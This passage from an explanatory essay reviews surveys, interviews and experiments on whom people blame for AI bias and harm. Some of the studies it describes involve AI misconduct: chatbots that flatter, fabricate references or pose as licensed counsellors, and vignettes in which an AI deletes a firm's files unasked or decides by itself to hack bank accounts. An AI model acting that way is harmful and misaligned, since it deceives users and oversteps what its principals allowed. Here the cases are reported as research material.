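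In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 45% of respondents disagreed with treating AI as an "autonomous speaker", rather than a tool that humans use, when it generates false and harmful political content. Only 23% agreed. This suggests that many people would hold a human or a company responsible for the output, but not which one.

Wording can also change how much regulation the public appears to want. Verasight found that 10% of Americans favoured minimal regulation of AI, while the Rutgers researchers found 25%. Verasight offered people with mild views a middle option, "some regulation", which 34% of respondents chose. The Rutgers question contrasted strict regulation because of AI's risks with minimal regulation "to promote innovation", which gave people with mild views a reason to pick the minimal option. The surveys were a few months apart and used different panels, which may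 account for some of the gap.

Survey answers also depend on which institutions respondents can choose from. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* describes a survey that asked Americans whom they would trust most to manage AI systems. The six choices were the American government, a foreign government, a private company, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight. Respondents preferred the two kinds of partnership, neither of which was on Verasight's list.

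### Why people give companies a duty they doubt companies will meet

Companies top Verasight's list even though most Americans have little confidence in them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

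These beliefs are compatible. People may think the company should keep AI safe because it builds the product, understands it best and makes money from it, and still doubt that it will. Similarly, most of us think that drivers should keep to the speed limit but expect many of them to break it.

Verasight and Pew polled different people, so their results can't show how many people both give companies the main responsibility and have little confidence in them. If 43% hold the first view and 59% hold the second, the overlap could be anywhere from 2% to 43% of the public.

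YouGov's British poll asked the same people who was most responsible for incidents involving AI and how to prevent them. While 56% held the AI company most responsible, only 24% favoured industry self-regulation, so at least 32% held the company responsible without favouring self-regulation. That is more than half of those who named the company. More respondents supported making companies legally liable for damage (64%), regulating their testing more strictly (61%) and independent audits before deployment (42%).

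An earlier British survey gives a similar impression. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports a survey of UK adults that the research organisation ran in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen used a panel recruited by random sampling, which tends to represent the public better than one that people choose to join.

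The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* adds that over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. Because the alternative was private companies alone, people could choose regulators and still expect companies to do much of the work.

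Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents thought all 13 were important for technology companies and governments to manage, but had only low to moderate trust in either to do it. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the same pattern in later surveys, from 2024 and autumn 2025, where people overwhelmingly supported guardrails but had little confidence in government or industry to provide them.

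Confidence in the government also changes faster than we would expect beliefs about its duties to change. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Yet in Verasight's survey of voters, Democrats were still at least as likely as Republicans to give the government the main responsibility for AI safety (33% to 29%). Many Democrats seem to have lost confidence in the government without changing their minds about what it ought to do.

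The students Talukdar and Salmani surveyed were almost evenly divided on whether AI stakeholders, the people who build and run AI, would follow frameworks for equity, diversity and inclusion. 32% agreed, about a third were neutral, and only about a third disagreed, although the paper describes scepticism as the majority position. The mean response was 2.93 on a five-point scale.

People who doubt both companies and the government might conclude that they should check AI systems themselves, but these surveys did not ask about that. In May 2026, 78% of 1,000 American adults felt that they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI, including 49% who answered "not at all", according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). Only 7% felt that they had very much of a say.

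## What users and builders of AI say in interviews

Surveys show whom people hold responsible for AI but seldom show why, whereas an interviewer can ask for their reasons. Someone who picks "companies" from a list may think companies have the most control over AI, that they make the most money from it, or that nobody else on the list would do the work.

Researchers usually choose interviewees for their relevant experience rather than at random, a method called purposive sampling. Interviews with a few dozen people can reveal reasons that no survey listed, but not how common those reasons are. They can also miss a view entirely. If one person in ten held it, a random group of 24 would have about an 8% chance of including nobody who did, and a random group of six would have a 53% chance. Volunteers may also differ from other people in ways that make some views even easier to miss.

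### Where users think bias comes from

People's ideas about the cause of bias affect whom they hold responsible for it. For *Contextualizing User Perceptions about Biases for Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yuan, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 users of AI and 15 engineers in Mandarin. The users were aged 24 to 55 and university-educated, and none worked in AI. The engineers ranged from an intern to a chief executive, and 14 were men.

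The interviewers first asked people about biased results they had come across, then about cases from the news. In the low-stakes cases, an image search for chief executives returned pictures of men, an autocomplete feature made gender-based suggestions, and a translation service handled gender badly. In the high-stakes cases, AI influenced a credit limit, a hiring decision or the identification of a criminal.

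Many interviewees, both engineers and users, thought AI only reflected society. One woman said that the image search "just truthfully reflects the gender stereotypes people have" and doubted that Google could do anything about them. A man blamed the news media for reporting mostly on male executives. One engineer said "we users are the accomplices" and thought blaming the system at all was a distraction, since people had to stop saying biased things first.

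Society is partly responsible for AI's stereotypes, because models learn from what people write. But blaming society as a whole leaves nobody in particular responsible for fixing the search engine, and companies can do something about the problem. For example, later training made female characters much more common in OLMo 3's stories, although occupational stereotypes persisted.

Other users blamed the technology or its makers. Some suspected a faulty algorithm, though they couldn't say what was wrong with it. Others suspected that the designers held stereotypes, or that the company had built in the bias for its own benefit. Not all users who blamed the makers expected them to act. One woman thought autocorrection was biased because its designers were, but she planned to get used to it because "it is hard for the big companies to change".

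Some users blamed themselves. One man said that if users don't notice biased results, "it's we who should take responsibility", and that users need to improve their own judgement. Almost none of the engineers blamed themselves when they received a biased result. Yuan and colleagues warn that bias may thrive if users take the blame. This is plausible, but their evidence for self-blame is mixed, because another man they quote blamed his choice of keywords for irrelevant search results, which are not social bias.

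A few people saw little to object to. One man thought a woman's low credit limit made sense because, in his view, women buy more on impulse. Yuan and colleagues noticed that interviewees were less likely to spot a bias that matched their own beliefs. An engineer recognised that a system favoured men and felt he shouldn't use it, but said he would keep using it because it benefited him.

### What people want when the stakes are high

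Interviewees tolerated less bias in high-stakes cases but disagreed about which cases those were. Yuan and colleagues had counted hiring as high-stakes, but one man, who thought bias in medical AI could be a matter of life and death, said of a hiring tool biased against women that "it's unfair, but it just happened". Another man, who was much stricter, thought that where people's rights were at stake, nobody should use a system that worked less well for one race than another, even if it was always right for some groups.

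One woman said hiring worried her more than image search because a search engine returns results for a keyword, whereas a hiring tool seems to judge a person. An engineer wasn't sure the hiring tool was biased, since it might have screened out women for other reasons. Testing the tool with matched applications can help settle that question.

The comments on high-stakes cases are more about how AI should work than about who is at fault when it fails. One user wanted to know how accurate a face recognition system was before the authorities used it to identify criminals. Another thought that an AI system in court should consult the suspect and the prosecutor, and that the judge should be able to question its suggestions.

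Users also suggested ways for outsiders to check AI. One wanted independent experts to look for gender bias that the makers had missed. Another wanted companies to publish their algorithms so that people who understood them could examine them, because sometimes neither the user nor the engineer can tell what is wrong. A third thought that reviews by other users might help. These suggestions would leave most of the checking to experts or other users, which is understandable for hiring tools and face recognition, because an ordinary person has little chance of testing them.

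### Who controls what a chatbot says

Users often hold a company responsible because they think it controls the product, but they don't always think it has that control. Two studies of chatbots, neither about social bias, show how much this belief can vary.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot behaviour, such as flattery and unrequested product recommendations. Participants all discussed the same 11 conversations, each of which had a manipulative reply and a neutral one. In one conversation, a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor. Twenty-two participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two said nobody was responsible.

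The answers were different when a chatbot gave a list of academic references that it had probably made up. Thirteen participants named the model, 11 the company and two the user. The model's lead is too small to mean much, because the two would have tied if one person had switched to the company. The fall in the company's share is clearer, since at least 11 of the people who named the company for the fake counsellor did not name it for the references.

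The participants' reasons help explain the change. Those who blamed the company for the counsellor thought that someone had designed the chatbot to behave like that, or had allowed it to, probably for profit. Those who blamed the model for the references thought that its data or the way it works had produced them without anyone intending it. People may think about social bias in a similar way, though Shi and colleagues did not test this. A stereotyped story looks like an accident of the training data, so users might blame the company less for it than for a feature that someone evidently designed.

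Participants blamed users more when a chatbot flattered someone about their intelligence. Six held the user responsible. One of them said that users "just blindly trust" the model, though he held others responsible too. Other participants doubted that users could do much. One pointed out that people can't avoid political manipulation they don't notice, and the same is true of stereotypes.

Some people interviewed thought disclaimers made the company's responsibility less clear. Others didn't know whom to blame. Many of the 34 participants were studying or working in computing, and all used chatbots regularly, so they may have been more likely than most people to see bad behaviour as a property of the model.

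On Character.AI, people create chatbot characters for others to talk to, so responsibility may also fall on a character's creator. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) did not interview users but read 2,078 public Reddit posts from communities they frequent. In complaints about unpleasant or unexpected replies, some people blamed the platform, some blamed the character's creator for not knowing how to use the tools, and some suspected the person in the conversation of provoking the character.

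Kieserman and colleagues found no clear consensus on who was responsible, even among the creators. Some creators accepted responsibility and took their characters offline to rework them. Others put a disclaimer in the character's greeting to signal that they didn't fully control what it might say. Some users also believed that the characters learn from everyone's conversations, in which case many other people could be responsible for a bad reply.

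### What builders say they cannot control

People who build AI also talk about control, often to explain why the responsibility isn't all theirs. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who develop AI in Australia. A third worked mainly in companies, a third in the public sector and a third in universities. The interviews were about ethics in general, and social bias was only one of the concerns.

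The developers said other people made decisions before and after their own work. The law set the outer limits, employers had their own standards, and clients decided what the system was for. One developer said the firm would advise clients and wouldn't break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". Once the product was finished, users might do unexpected things with it, and the system might develop in ways nobody had planned.

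The developers kept some of the responsibility. Clients told them what to build but not how, so they had to make technical decisions that their clients didn't understand. One admitted making trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences", without seeing what they would mean for other people. Social bias can easily enter through such trade-offs. About 75% of the interviewees were men and about 85% were white, and people who have never experienced a particular kind of discrimination may not think to test for it.

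Company principles did not always give much guidance either. One developer called an employer highly ethical and said its motto drove the whole operation, but couldn't remember what the letters in the motto stood for.

Even staff whose job is to raise ethical problems may be unable to get them fixed. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes ethics staff at technology firms who lacked the authority to require a review, and managers who refused to delay a launch for them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, interviewed 26 practitioners and examined how a company's structure can help or hinder this work.

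These constraints are a reasonable defence for an individual engineer but a much weaker one for the company, because the company sets the deadline, accepts the client and decides whether ethics staff can stop a launch. Survey respondents who hold "companies" responsible are presumably thinking of those decisions as well as the engineer's, so an engineer who blames management may agree with them. Programmers in the 2018 Stack Overflow survey also tended to hold upper management responsible for harmful code.

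### Who knows enough to find the bias

Some builders expect users to catch a system's mistakes. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies in fields such as health care, vehicles and industrial processes. Most of them had taken steps to prevent harm, but Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the builders ultimately passed the main responsibility to the user, who was supposed to treat the system's suggestions critically.

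The users were professionals, such as doctors and factory workers, rather than members of the public using a chatbot. For a hiring tool, the equivalent would be a recruiter. Workday similarly argues that its customers keep full control of their hiring.

The interviewees also thought that users had little need to understand the technology. One worked on a system that makes suggestions to paper plant operators, who don't know what happens inside it. "We don't feel that they really need to know," the interviewee said. Another wondered how to make users aware that the system's information was uncertain, but hadn't really spoken to them.

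It is hard to defend both positions on social bias. A doctor can check a suggestion against the symptoms of the patient in the room. But if a system is slightly less accurate for women, the difference may show up only across hundreds of patients, and the developer or the hospital is much better placed to look for it.

Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed only six people, and they quote none of them when reporting that developers pass responsibility on. They also left fairness out of the study, so their interviewees might have answered differently about bias. All six said ethics was useful but that their development practices didn't take it into account. The interviewees thought of harm mainly as physical or as affecting individuals, and paid little attention to effects on society. A developer with that idea of harm could easily overlook a hiring tool that rejects one group slightly more often.

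Other interviews also suggest that fairness gets less attention than safety. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each participant first picked the three or four ethical principles, out of eight, most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and privacy in 17, compared with 13 for accountability and 10 for fairness. The difference may reflect CSIRO's work rather than neglect, because much of its research is on subjects such as agriculture and the environment, where social bias may be less of a risk.

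The University of Michigan reports that engineers who strongly separated technical work from social concerns were less likely to recognise bias in technology or to consider it part of their professional responsibility.

The organisations that buy AI may not ask about it either. One developer whom Orr and Davis interviewed said that accountability never came up in discussions with clients, because "they don't understand what they don't understand". This is only the developer's side, but if it is accurate, a developer may be waiting for a client to set ethical requirements while the client assumes that the developer has dealt with them.

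### Who profits and who can choose

Users see a company's profits as a reason both to hold it responsible and to be suspicious of it. One of the women Yuan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know who owned an AI system's data, who had made the system and who would benefit from it, in case there was a conflict of interest. Many of the young people in Shi and colleagues' study assumed that manipulation served the company's interests.

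Builders tend to describe profit as a pressure on their own work. A developer told Orr and Davis that managers ask data scientists to maximise profits or clicks and give them no moral guidance. In this developer's example, a company's advertisements ended up on a neo-Nazi website because they did so well there, although nobody had wanted to support the site. The same developer saw an advantage in regulation because it lets a chief executive do the right thing without having to defend it to shareholders.

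Vakkuri and colleagues also found that developers thought about responsibility mainly in terms of money, customers and the law. Such developers might still test for bias if a biased product would lose them a contract or get them sued, but they would have less reason to test if the bias harmed only applicants who never found out about it.

Builders also justify passing on responsibility by saying that users choose what to do with the product. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees compared AI developers to gun makers, who aren't the ones who shoot: "you just did your job and you made the tool". The comparison fits deliberate misuse, such as using an image generator to humiliate a colleague, much better than it fits social bias, because an employer may not know that a hiring tool is biased.

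A more optimistic interviewee expected people to stop using companies that proved untrustworthy. Some users see leaving as their only power. When Shi and colleagues asked about a politically slanted chatbot, one participant said that "the only thing I can do is not use it". Leaving may be enough when a chatbot has several competitors, but Yuan and colleagues point out that people often have few or no alternatives in civil matters, such as the courts. Job applicants also can't avoid an employer's screening tool without giving up on the job.

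### Sharing responsibility with the people affected

Professionals who spoke specifically about social bias wanted more people to help deal with it. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed people in North America who develop AI, manage AI projects or advise on them. The dissertation usually gives the number of participants as nine, but its participant table lists ten and one passage mentions eleven. Malone-Gawu recruited them through professional networks and referrals from other participants, which probably favoured people who already cared about bias.

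Malone-Gawu concludes that the interviewees wanted developers, users and communities to share responsibility for keeping AI free of social bias. Their proposals included community boards to oversee data, ethics panels with members from different fields, and workshops where people affected by a system could help design it. One interviewee said that nobody can talk about fairness "if the people most affected aren't in the room". Another supported open-source AI because it "gives people control to fix bias themselves".

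Both remarks are about giving people more power. Neither interviewee said that ordinary users have a duty to test AI or are to blame if they don't. Someone could reasonably want a say in how employers use hiring tools and still expect the vendor to do the testing.

Sharing responsibility did not reduce what interviewees expected of companies. One thought that auditing a model should be as routine as testing its security. Another warned that if ethics isn't someone's job from the first day, "it becomes nobody's job at all". A third complained that without common standards, fairness depends on what each company values.

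Some interviewees were also worn out by raising fairness in meetings that always ended with deadlines and performance targets. The strain was greater for women and members of racial minorities when colleagues relied on them to speak for everyone who wasn't there. "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy," one said. Community boards and design workshops could place the same burden on people outside the company, perhaps without paying them.

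## Experiments on whom people blame for a biased decision

Interviewees can give reasons for holding someone responsible, such as who controls an AI system or who profits from it. But people don't always know what influenced their judgement, and two people who disagree about blame may differ in many other ways too. To isolate the cause, researchers run experiments using a short story, called a vignette, in which an AI system does some harm. They write versions that differ in one feature and randomly assign each participant to read one. If readers of one version blame the developer more, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, researchers can conclude that the feature caused it.

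The drawback is that participants judge invented people, and nobody pays or loses a job because of what they answer.

### A rejected programmer and an untreated patient

Lima and colleagues ran three such experiments on biased decisions, with 1,153 participants in the United States. In the hiring study, with 209 participants, a technology firm called Systemy uses an AI system to hire programmers, and the system rejects an applicant called Taylor. In one version, the system gives no reason. In the other two, the reason is either that Taylor lacks the necessary experience or that Taylor is a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and its "user" deserved.

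Lima and colleagues use "user" to mean the deployer, which in this story is Systemy, so their results are not evidence about individuals who use a chatbot.

Another 406 people read a story about a hospital where an AI system decides which emergency patients need urgent care. Taylor arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in the left arm, which are common symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classes her as non-critical. Depending on the version of the story, the system again gives no reason, an ordinary reason (she has no pre-existing conditions) or a biased one (she is a woman). Lima and colleagues also varied the ending. After waiting eight hours, Taylor either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies.

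These stories are unrealistic, because rejecting someone for being a woman is illegal in the United States and no employer there would admit to it. Lima and colleagues therefore repeated the hospital study with 538 people and more kinds of patient. Taylor was now either a woman or an African American, with symptoms of either a heart attack or kidney failure. Doctors may lawfully consider race in some decisions about kidney disease, so a system that gave race as its reason was more realistic. Participants found the decisions based on race about as unfair as those based on gender.

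### Unfairness counts against developers and harm against deployers

Participants blamed both the developer and Systemy more when the AI system's stated reason was that Taylor was a woman. To show how much each feature of a story mattered, Lima and colleagues report a measure called partial eta squared:

partial η² = variation due to the feature ÷ (variation due to the feature + unexplained variation)

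A value of 0.17 means the feature accounts for 17% of the variation in blame that other features of the story don't explain. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

| What changed in the story | Blame of the developer | Blame of the deployer | Blame of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason, hiring study | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 (not significant) |
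| Stated reason, hospital study | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stated reason, repeated hospital study | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Patient's death, hospital study | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Patient's death, repeated hospital study | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In both hospital studies, a discriminatory reason mattered more for how much people blamed the developer, and the patient's death mattered more for how much they blamed the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer influences how the system reaches and explains its decisions, while the hospital decides whether to use it and what happens to patients as a result.

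The hospital in the story also left a woman with symptoms of a heart attack waiting for eight hours. Some participants may have blamed the staff for not examining her, whatever the computer recommended. In explaining their ratings, 194 people mentioned how the organisation had used the system, for example by saying that "humans should still be reviewing the decisions".

The result on harm may not apply to hiring tools. Lima and colleagues did not vary how much the rejection harmed Taylor, and participants rated it only moderately harmful (3.86 out of 6). The discriminatory reason also affected blame of the employer more than blame of the hospital. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool therefore can't count on the public to blame only the vendor.

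The extra blame also depended on the system openly giving a discriminatory reason. When it gave no reason, participants blamed the developer and the deployer about as much as when it cited Taylor's lack of experience. A real hiring tool doesn't state a discriminatory reason, so its developer might escape the extra blame even if the tool is equally biased. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could also write explanations that hide discrimination.

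In these studies, an AI system's explanation of its decision did not change how much people blamed the developer or the deployer, unless the explanation was discriminatory. Some scholars hope that such explanations will make it easier to hold people responsible for AI decisions.

People also disagree about what is unfair. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that help make hiring or bail decisions. Participants across the political spectrum approved of an algorithm that treated all groups alike and objected to one that favoured historically privileged groups. But when a hiring algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups, liberals rated it about as highly as the neutral one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured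 privileged groups.

That study did not measure blame. Gao and colleagues found a small gap in favour of Black names in some newer models. If people blame developers because of unfairness, they will probably disagree about whether to blame the developers of these models, since some might see nothing wrong with the gap.

### Whether people think a machine can be to blame

A discriminatory reason made almost no difference to how much participants blamed the AI system itself. Their ratings of the system depended much more on whether they thought a machine could be to blame at all.

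Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons 993 participants gave for their ratings of the AI system. Those who pointed to the machine's role in the decision rated its blame about 1.8 points higher on the 0-to-6 scale. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software rated it about 1.4 points lower, and those who mentioned its programming about 1.0 point lower.

This evidence is partly circular, because someone who has just given the AI a 5 for blame is likely to write that the AI is to blame. In an experiment, Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed participants' views of how independent the system was, so the experiment couldn't show whether people blame a more independent system more.

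Participants who pointed to the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by about 0.3 points. This result does not support the common worry that companies will escape blame if people direct it at the machine. But participants rated each party separately, so blaming the AI did not leave them with less blame to give the developer.

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

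None of the stories Lima and colleagues used had a human making the decision. For that comparison, they cite experiments by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, who found that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. People were also more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm had made an unfair decision. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people think algorithms lack the kind of mind that could hold a prejudice, and so are less likely to have a discriminatory motive.

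If that is right, biased AI may attract less public pressure than an equally biased recruiter, even though it can affect far more people.

A survey experiment by the research organisation RAND seems to point the other way. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) described to 5,000 American adults a well-qualified job seeker who sends in a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. The process was unfair according to 65.3% of those who read that an AI algorithm had assessed the applicant, compared with 23.4% of those who read that human resources staff had done it.

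People seem to have objected to the algorithm mainly for reasons other than bias. About 80% thought the algorithm might not identify the best candidates, compared with 60% for human staff. Similar shares thought the algorithm (55.3%) and the staff (52.5%) might be biased against certain groups. When Treyger and colleagues asked who generally makes less biased decisions, 60% of non-Hispanic white respondents and 56% of other respondents chose AI.

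Both sets of results can be right, because RAND's story gave no sign of discrimination and people can dislike having an algorithm judge them without suspecting it of prejudice. An applicant with those views might well complain that a hiring tool is inaccurate or impersonal, but might not think to ask whether it treats women or Black applicants differently.

### Whether people would take legal action

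Treyger and colleagues also asked respondents whether they would take legal action if they were the rejected applicant. Among those who thought the process was unfair, 48.0% of people who had read about an algorithm said they would be likely to join a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many people), compared with 41.7% of those who had read about human staff. Fewer said they would be likely to file their own lawsuit (24.6% for the algorithm and 27.5% for the staff), and that difference was not significant.

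The difference is much larger among all participants, because far more people thought the algorithm was unfair than thought the human staff were. About 31% of those who read about the algorithm both thought the process was unfair and said they would probably join a class action, compared with about 10% of those who read about human staff.

People were more willing to complain or appeal when the decision was clearly wrong. In RAND's other story, a state agency denies unemployment benefits to an entitled claimant because it wrongly suspects fraud. Of those who thought an algorithm's decision was unfair in this story, 87.2% said they would be likely to file a complaint or an appeal, compared with 48.5% in the hiring story. The stories differ in other ways, since the claimant had a legal right to the money and nobody has a right to a particular job. But it makes sense that people are more willing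 to complain when they can see that a decision is wrong, which a rejected job applicant usually can't.

These results all reflect what participants said they would do, and some of their answers were inconsistent. In the hiring story, 56.5% of those who thought the algorithm was unfair also said they would likely take no action. At least 5% must therefore have said both that they would probably file a complaint and that they would probably do nothing.

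Treyger and colleagues conclude that the use of an algorithm is unlikely to discourage people from taking legal action. But all their respondents knew who had made the decision, and many real applicants don't.

### Where the blame goes when the AI can't take it

Two experiments from 2026 looked at how people divide blame between an AI system and the people around it. Both included individual users, whom Lima and colleagues left out, but neither was about social bias.

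In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four stories: criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man gives his friend a harmful weight-loss plan from a chatbot, an author's manuscript leaks because an editor used AI, or an AI system deletes a business's files. Participants could blame the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The study counts the company behind the AI as the deployer, whether or not it also developed the model.

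The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the four parties.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

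In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so in 97 of the 389 judgements that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. One juror wrote that the AI deserved the most blame because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

In the second phase, those jurors had to reassign the AI's share of the fault. They often gave at least part of it to the victim or the user, but how often depends on what we compare their answers with. Three participants started with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript (10% for the author, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the editor who used the AI and 15% for the AI itself) but then reassigned the AI's share differently.

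| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 increased everyone's share in proportion, so the victim and the user together gained 8 points. P033 moved far more to the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share.

If we think the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, P099 and P033 both shifted blame to the wrong people, and jurors wrongly moved fault to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%). If we think it is acceptable to increase the share of everyone other than the AI in proportion, only P033 shifted blame to the wrong people, and the count falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The second total excludes two judgements that had put all the fault on the AI, which left no other shares to increase.

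There is a case for either standard. An employer usually has to answer for an employee's mistakes, and we could treat a company's AI the same way. But when a defendant can't pay, American law more often divides the unpaid share proportionally. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to either standard.

Both percentages cover only judgements that had blamed the AI. They come to about 18% and 7% of all 389 judgements. Some people may also have just changed their minds. We can't tell how much answers would have changed anyway, because the study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list.

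The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim more money. Some participants learned of a cut-off rule, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear half the fault or more. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed a cut-off after people learned of the rule, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not heard of one. One juror lowered the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to secure some compensation, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

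People might shift less blame to victims in cases of social bias. Nguyen and colleagues wrote all four stories so that the victim was partly at fault, for example by ignoring advice to back up files. A rejected applicant has probably done nothing to contribute to a hiring tool's bias. The employer and the vendor are more likely to blame each other, and Colorado's 2026 law provides for dividing fault between them.

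### What happens to the user when a developer enters the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which an AI system is involved in hacking a bank. In one story, a man asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it works out for itself that hacking accounts is the best way. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in Britain and the United States gave the AI an average blame rating of 74 and the man 50.

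Another group read a version that also mentioned the AI's developer, which had not run proper security tests. The developer's average rating was 82, the AI's was 68 and Henry's was 36. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the developer without lowering Henry's rating.

The fall in Henry's rating is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced blame of the user but did not affect blame of the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the AI's rating also fell, by about 5 points compared with Henry's 13, and the difference between the two falls was not significant.

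The two versions also came from separate studies, and only in the version with the developer, Henry goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. If anything, we would expect his absence to make people blame him more, so it can't easily explain why they blamed him less.

The developer made no such difference when Henry was clearly guilty because he had explicitly told the AI to hack the bank. The blame he received averaged 87 without the developer and 88 with it. A user who asks a chatbot for a story and gets a stereotyped nurse is more like the Henry who asked for money, because both requests were innocent. People might therefore blame that user less if a survey question mentions the chatbot's developer. This is another reason to check which parties a survey mentions before comparing its results with other surveys'.

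### What blame reveals about the duty to test

The party that gets the most blame for a biased decision may not be the one that should have tested for bias. Lima and colleagues' study can help check this because participants rated duty as well as blame. After each story, they rated how responsible each party was for ensuring that the decision was correct.

The features that changed blame had little or no effect on ratings of duty. In the hiring study, the openly sexist reason raised blame of the developer and the employer but did not significantly change ratings of anyone's duty. In the hospital studies, the patient's death raised blame of the hospital but had at most a small effect on ratings of duty.

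Blame seems a poor guide to who should test an AI system for bias, because it depends partly on how things turned out, which nobody knows when deciding whether to run a test. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort patients has the same duty to check it whether or not a patient later dies. If we used blame to decide who should test, we would expect more of the hospital after a death than if the patient had survived.

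The ratings of duty are a better guide, and they were high for both organisations. In the hiring study, the developer averaged 4.10 out of 6 and the employer 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the AI system. In the two hospital studies, the hospital averaged 4.71 and 4.93, and the developer 4.40 and 4.33. Participants evidently thought that the duty to make sure decisions are correct belonged to both organisations, not mainly to the developer.

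Even these ratings don't show who should test for bias. Ensuring that a decision is correct could mean testing the system before release or having a recruiter read the applications it rejects. Participants may have expected the developer to do the first and the employer the second. A single decision can also look correct even when the system is biased.

Duty does affect blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. When two parties had both contributed to the harm unintentionally and one met more of these conditions, jurors gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs. Assigning the same shares at random would have produced this result in about 58% of pairs.

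But we can't infer someone's duty from their share of the fault. When two parties had the same combination of obligation and ability, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs. The jurors also judged obligation from one-line descriptions the researchers had written. The result therefore shows how people assign fault once they know who had a duty, but gives little evidence of who they think should have it.

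Carro and Lagnado's experiment comes closest to the question of testing, because the developer's failure in their stories was about testing. The developer that had not tested properly received an average blame rating of 82. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer had tested the AI and found that it could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. That developer's average was 78, not significantly different. People seem to expect a developer to act on its test results as well as to run the tests.

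No version showed the developer testing thoroughly and fixing what it found, so we don't know how much that would have reduced its blame. Both stories also made clear that the developer had done something wrong, which would probably raise its blame in any experiment.

There is even less evidence about individual users. Lima and colleagues asked only about the duties of organisations and AI systems. The other experiments included individual users, but in cases of hacking, scams, a harmful diet, a leak and lost files, and the users' mistakes were things like leaving an AI unsupervised. Participants who blamed Henry for going shopping may have thought that people should watch an AI while it works for them, which is a much smaller demand than testing a chatbot for bias against other people.

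## Why people who worry about bias may still not test for it

Testing a chatbot for bias takes the tester's time, but most of the benefit goes to other people. If a user reports that a chatbot nearly always describes nurses as women and the developer corrects this, everyone who uses the chatbot benefits, including those who did nothing. In economics, a public good is a benefit that people get whether or not they helped produce it, and free-riding is taking that benefit while leaving the work to others.

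### Waiting for someone else to do it

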